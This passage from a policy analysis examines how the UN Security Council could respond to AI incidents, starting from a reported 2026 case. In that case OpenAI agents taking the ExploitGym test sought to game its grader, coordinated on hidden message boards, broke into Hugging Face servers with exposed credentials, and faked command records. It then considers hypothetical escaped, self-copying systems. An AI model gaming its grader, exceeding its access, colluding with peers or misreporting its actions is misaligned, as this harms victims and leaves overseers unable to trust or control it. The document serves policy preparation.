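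Resolution 1368 is a better model for the first day after an AI-enabled attack, because the Council used it to condemn the 9/11 attacks and call for those responsible to face justice, without saying who they were.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest the Council has come to a real test on AI is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The trouble began on 12 May, when agents in training started leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. They had the store rebuilt, which erased the notes, and testing resumed.

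On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the flaws, but thought the grading program would catch them, so they looked for information about how it worked.

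On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and on 12 July they gained administrator control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The grading program did not contain the check the agents had anticipated, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

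The independent evaluator METR investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. According to the report, the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people rather than the grading program.

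These findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they leave out much of what a government would want to know. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed on the questions with them and could remove non-public information from the report. They could not run the main model involved, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the full extent of the security breach.

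For more than a week, nobody outside OpenAI could have told the Council who was responsible. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Three days later it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on 26 August.

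The Council held no emergency meeting. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict, according to the Center on International Cooperation. It held its first formal meeting on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, 64 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that meeting covered the subject in general. Stanciuc reports that Bengio told members the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". The Council had adopted no resolution in response by early December.

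### Why no resolution followed

By late July it was known that an American company, not an enemy, was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The company admitted that it had lost control of its own agents during a test. The agents caused no known deaths, and the attack had ended before the public learned who was behind it. The Council therefore had little reason to order anything urgently, and a finding of a threat to the peace would have been hard to defend.

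The politics were also unfavourable. OpenAI is based in the United States, a permanent member that opposes global AI governance. France was willing to convene a meeting but could not get binding rules past American opposition. No draft resolution was ready, and the speakers on 23 September asked for different things.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that month, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But Washington planned to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing directly, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. At their summit, the two governments agreed on the channel for AI incidents and on a memorandum to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree*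 (2026). A disaster would put more pressure on both governments to use the Council as well.

### A biological attack aided by AI

The forecasts for this and the next two scenarios are judgements, based on the Council's membership in 2027 and governments' positions in late 2026.

Suppose a terrorist group releases an altered virus in two cities and kills several hundred people, and police find records showing that an AI model helped the group make the virus. The Council would almost certainly condemn the attack unanimously and call it a threat to international peace and security within a day or two of governments confirming that it was deliberate.

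A binding resolution would probably follow in three to eight weeks, with at least 13 votes and no veto. Terrorists would again be a common enemy, resolutions 1373 and 1540 would provide most of the wording, and at least one permanent member would probably push hard for it. The most likely new duties are stricter controls on synthetic DNA, faster sharing of evidence and penalties for knowingly helping such a group with AI.

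The Council would find it harder to agree on duties for AI developers, since China would still resist a ban on publishing model weights and the United States would still resist international rules on testing. It might therefore act quickly against the terrorists but leave most rules for the AI industry to national governments.

Identifying the attackers could take much longer than the vote. In 2001, some commentators suspected that Iraq was behind the anthrax letters. The FBI did not publicly name the man it held responsible, an American government scientist, until August 2008. The Council could order better controls on DNA without knowing who had carried out an attack, but it should not punish a state on the basis of an early theory.

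### A runaway system from an American or Chinese laboratory

Suppose AI agents escape from a leading American laboratory, copy themselves onto rented servers in 20 countries and disrupt hospitals in Brazil and India. The laboratory cannot stop them. Nine Council members could force an emergency meeting within a day or two.

The Council would probably begin with a statement calling for cooperation. If hospitals remained shut, it might find a threat to the peace after one to three weeks, using the Ebola resolution as a model. It would almost certainly not sanction the laboratory or order the United States to halt AI training, because the United States could veto either.

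But the American government might want a different kind of binding resolution. Its police cannot switch off a server in a country that refuses to cooperate. The Council could order every state to find and isolate copies of the system, without placing special obligations on the United States. Such a resolution would have perhaps a one in three chance of passing within a month, with 12 to 15 votes. China might support it to protect its own networks, but would want assurance that it could not be used to inspect Chinese data centres.

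If the system came from a Chinese laboratory, the same bargain would be possible, but a quarrel over blame would be more likely. The United States might insist on naming China, as it did over COVID-19, and China would then veto or delay the text. A resolution that did not name the developer would have a better chance of passing. In either case, Washington and Beijing would probably talk to each other before negotiating with the other thirteen members.

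Confusion could be even more dangerous before anyone identified the source. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. If the target had been a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have gone a week without knowing whether American intelligence was behind the attack. An early Council meeting could at least let the United States say publicly that the attack was an accident, though China might not believe it.

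### A secret project in a middle power

The Council would react slowest to a secret AI project that had not yet hurt anyone. In the earlier example, a government has 60,000 advanced chips and is about to start a dangerous training run. The Council would know who was responsible and could base a resolution on its sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and the United States would probably press for action. But there would have been no shock to prompt the Council to act.

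The Security Council sanctioned North Korea five days after its nuclear test, but took more than four years to sanction Iran after its secret enrichment plant was exposed. A half-finished training run is more like the Iranian plant, because the government responsible can insist that its purpose is peaceful.

The Council would therefore probably begin by calling for talks and access for experts, and might also find that the project was "likely to endanger" peace. That could take one to three months. The chance of a chip embargo within 90 days is perhaps one in ten, because China and Russia would demand evidence and object to another American-led sanctions regime. An embargo would need at least nine votes and would probably draw several abstentions.

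An incident could improve those odds greatly. If the project's agents shut down a neighbour's power grid, China might judge that protecting the government was no longer worthwhile, as it did with North Korea in 2006. An embargo and an order to admit inspectors could then pass within two to four weeks. But the training run might be well advanced by then, and the model might already have been copied abroad.

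### A crisis that unfolds in hours

The Council can meet at any hour. Article 28 of the Charter requires it to be able to function continuously, so every member keeps a representative in New York. But the Council still has to agree on a text, often after representatives have consulted their capitals, and national authorities then have to carry it out. The United States took nine days to carry out the arms embargo on Rwanda.

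OpenAI's agents went from finding exposed credentials to controlling groups of Hugging Face machines in about two days. Even a resolution adopted as quickly as the one on Kuwait would probably have come too late to stop them, and that resolution only demanded that Iraq withdraw, which Iraq did not do. Those who can act within hours are the developer, the companies that own the machines and the governments with authority over them. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off access.

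The Council could be more useful over the following days and weeks. It could order states to preserve records, isolate surviving copies of the AI system and admit investigators. It could also press governments not to retaliate before they knew who was responsible. None of this would help if the system caused irreversible harm in the first few hours.

One way to gain time would be to adopt the order before the emergency:

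> "*Decides* that, when the Secretary-General gives notice that an AI system is spreading beyond its operator's control, all States shall for 72 hours require the owners of the machines named in the notice to isolate them and preserve their records, unless the Council decides otherwise."

Such a clause would let the Council act without a new vote. The Secretary-General would need technical advisers to confirm the alarm, because an attacker could forge evidence to get a hospital's computers disconnected. The clause should therefore exempt machines that lives depend on and let their owners isolate the dangerous software instead. The United States and China would have to agree in advance to an order that might apply to their own companies, so the clause is unlikely to be adopted unless a serious incident has already frightened both.

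### What the Council could prepare

A simpler step is to draft texts in advance. Elected members could circulate an opening resolution that leaves blanks for the date and the harm, and names no culprit until investigators have reported. It could ask states to preserve evidence, help the victims and share technical information. A second draft could contain binding orders to isolate machines. A permanent member could still veto either one, but diplomats would not have to define an AI agent or a model copy during an emergency.

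The Council also needs engineers it can consult at short notice. The Center on International Cooperation believes the permanent members disagree too much to create a dedicated body on AI, and recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert groups instead. The Council could keep a list of specialists from several countries, some cleared to handle secret information, and use a procedural vote to invite them to speak. The list should include people who do not work for the leading developers, since the meeting may be about those companies.

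Advisers can do little without access to the systems. METR has asked that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and OpenAI took until 29 July to agree on their investigation, eight days after the public disclosure, and METR then had to return twice because the data were incomplete. Governments could require developers to accept standard terms for such access before training a frontier model.

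Incident reporting would let the Council start responding earlier. According to Xinhua, Altman asked in September for rapid systems to report and classify AI incidents, and for secure channels linking governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the AI policy institute IAPS, calls for shared definitions, routine exchanges, notification procedures and reviews after an incident. The new US-China channel could take up all four, but it would do little for the Council unless serious alerts also reached the UN.

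The two governments could agree to tell the Secretary-General whenever an AI system crossed a border and its operator could not stop it. Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter that might threaten international peace, even if no member has asked for a meeting. António Guterres used the article in December 2023 over Gaza.

A reporting duty should also cover near misses. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board and accessing the internet, but the information did not reach the people handling the July security incident. A rule that applied only after outsiders were harmed would not have required a report in May.
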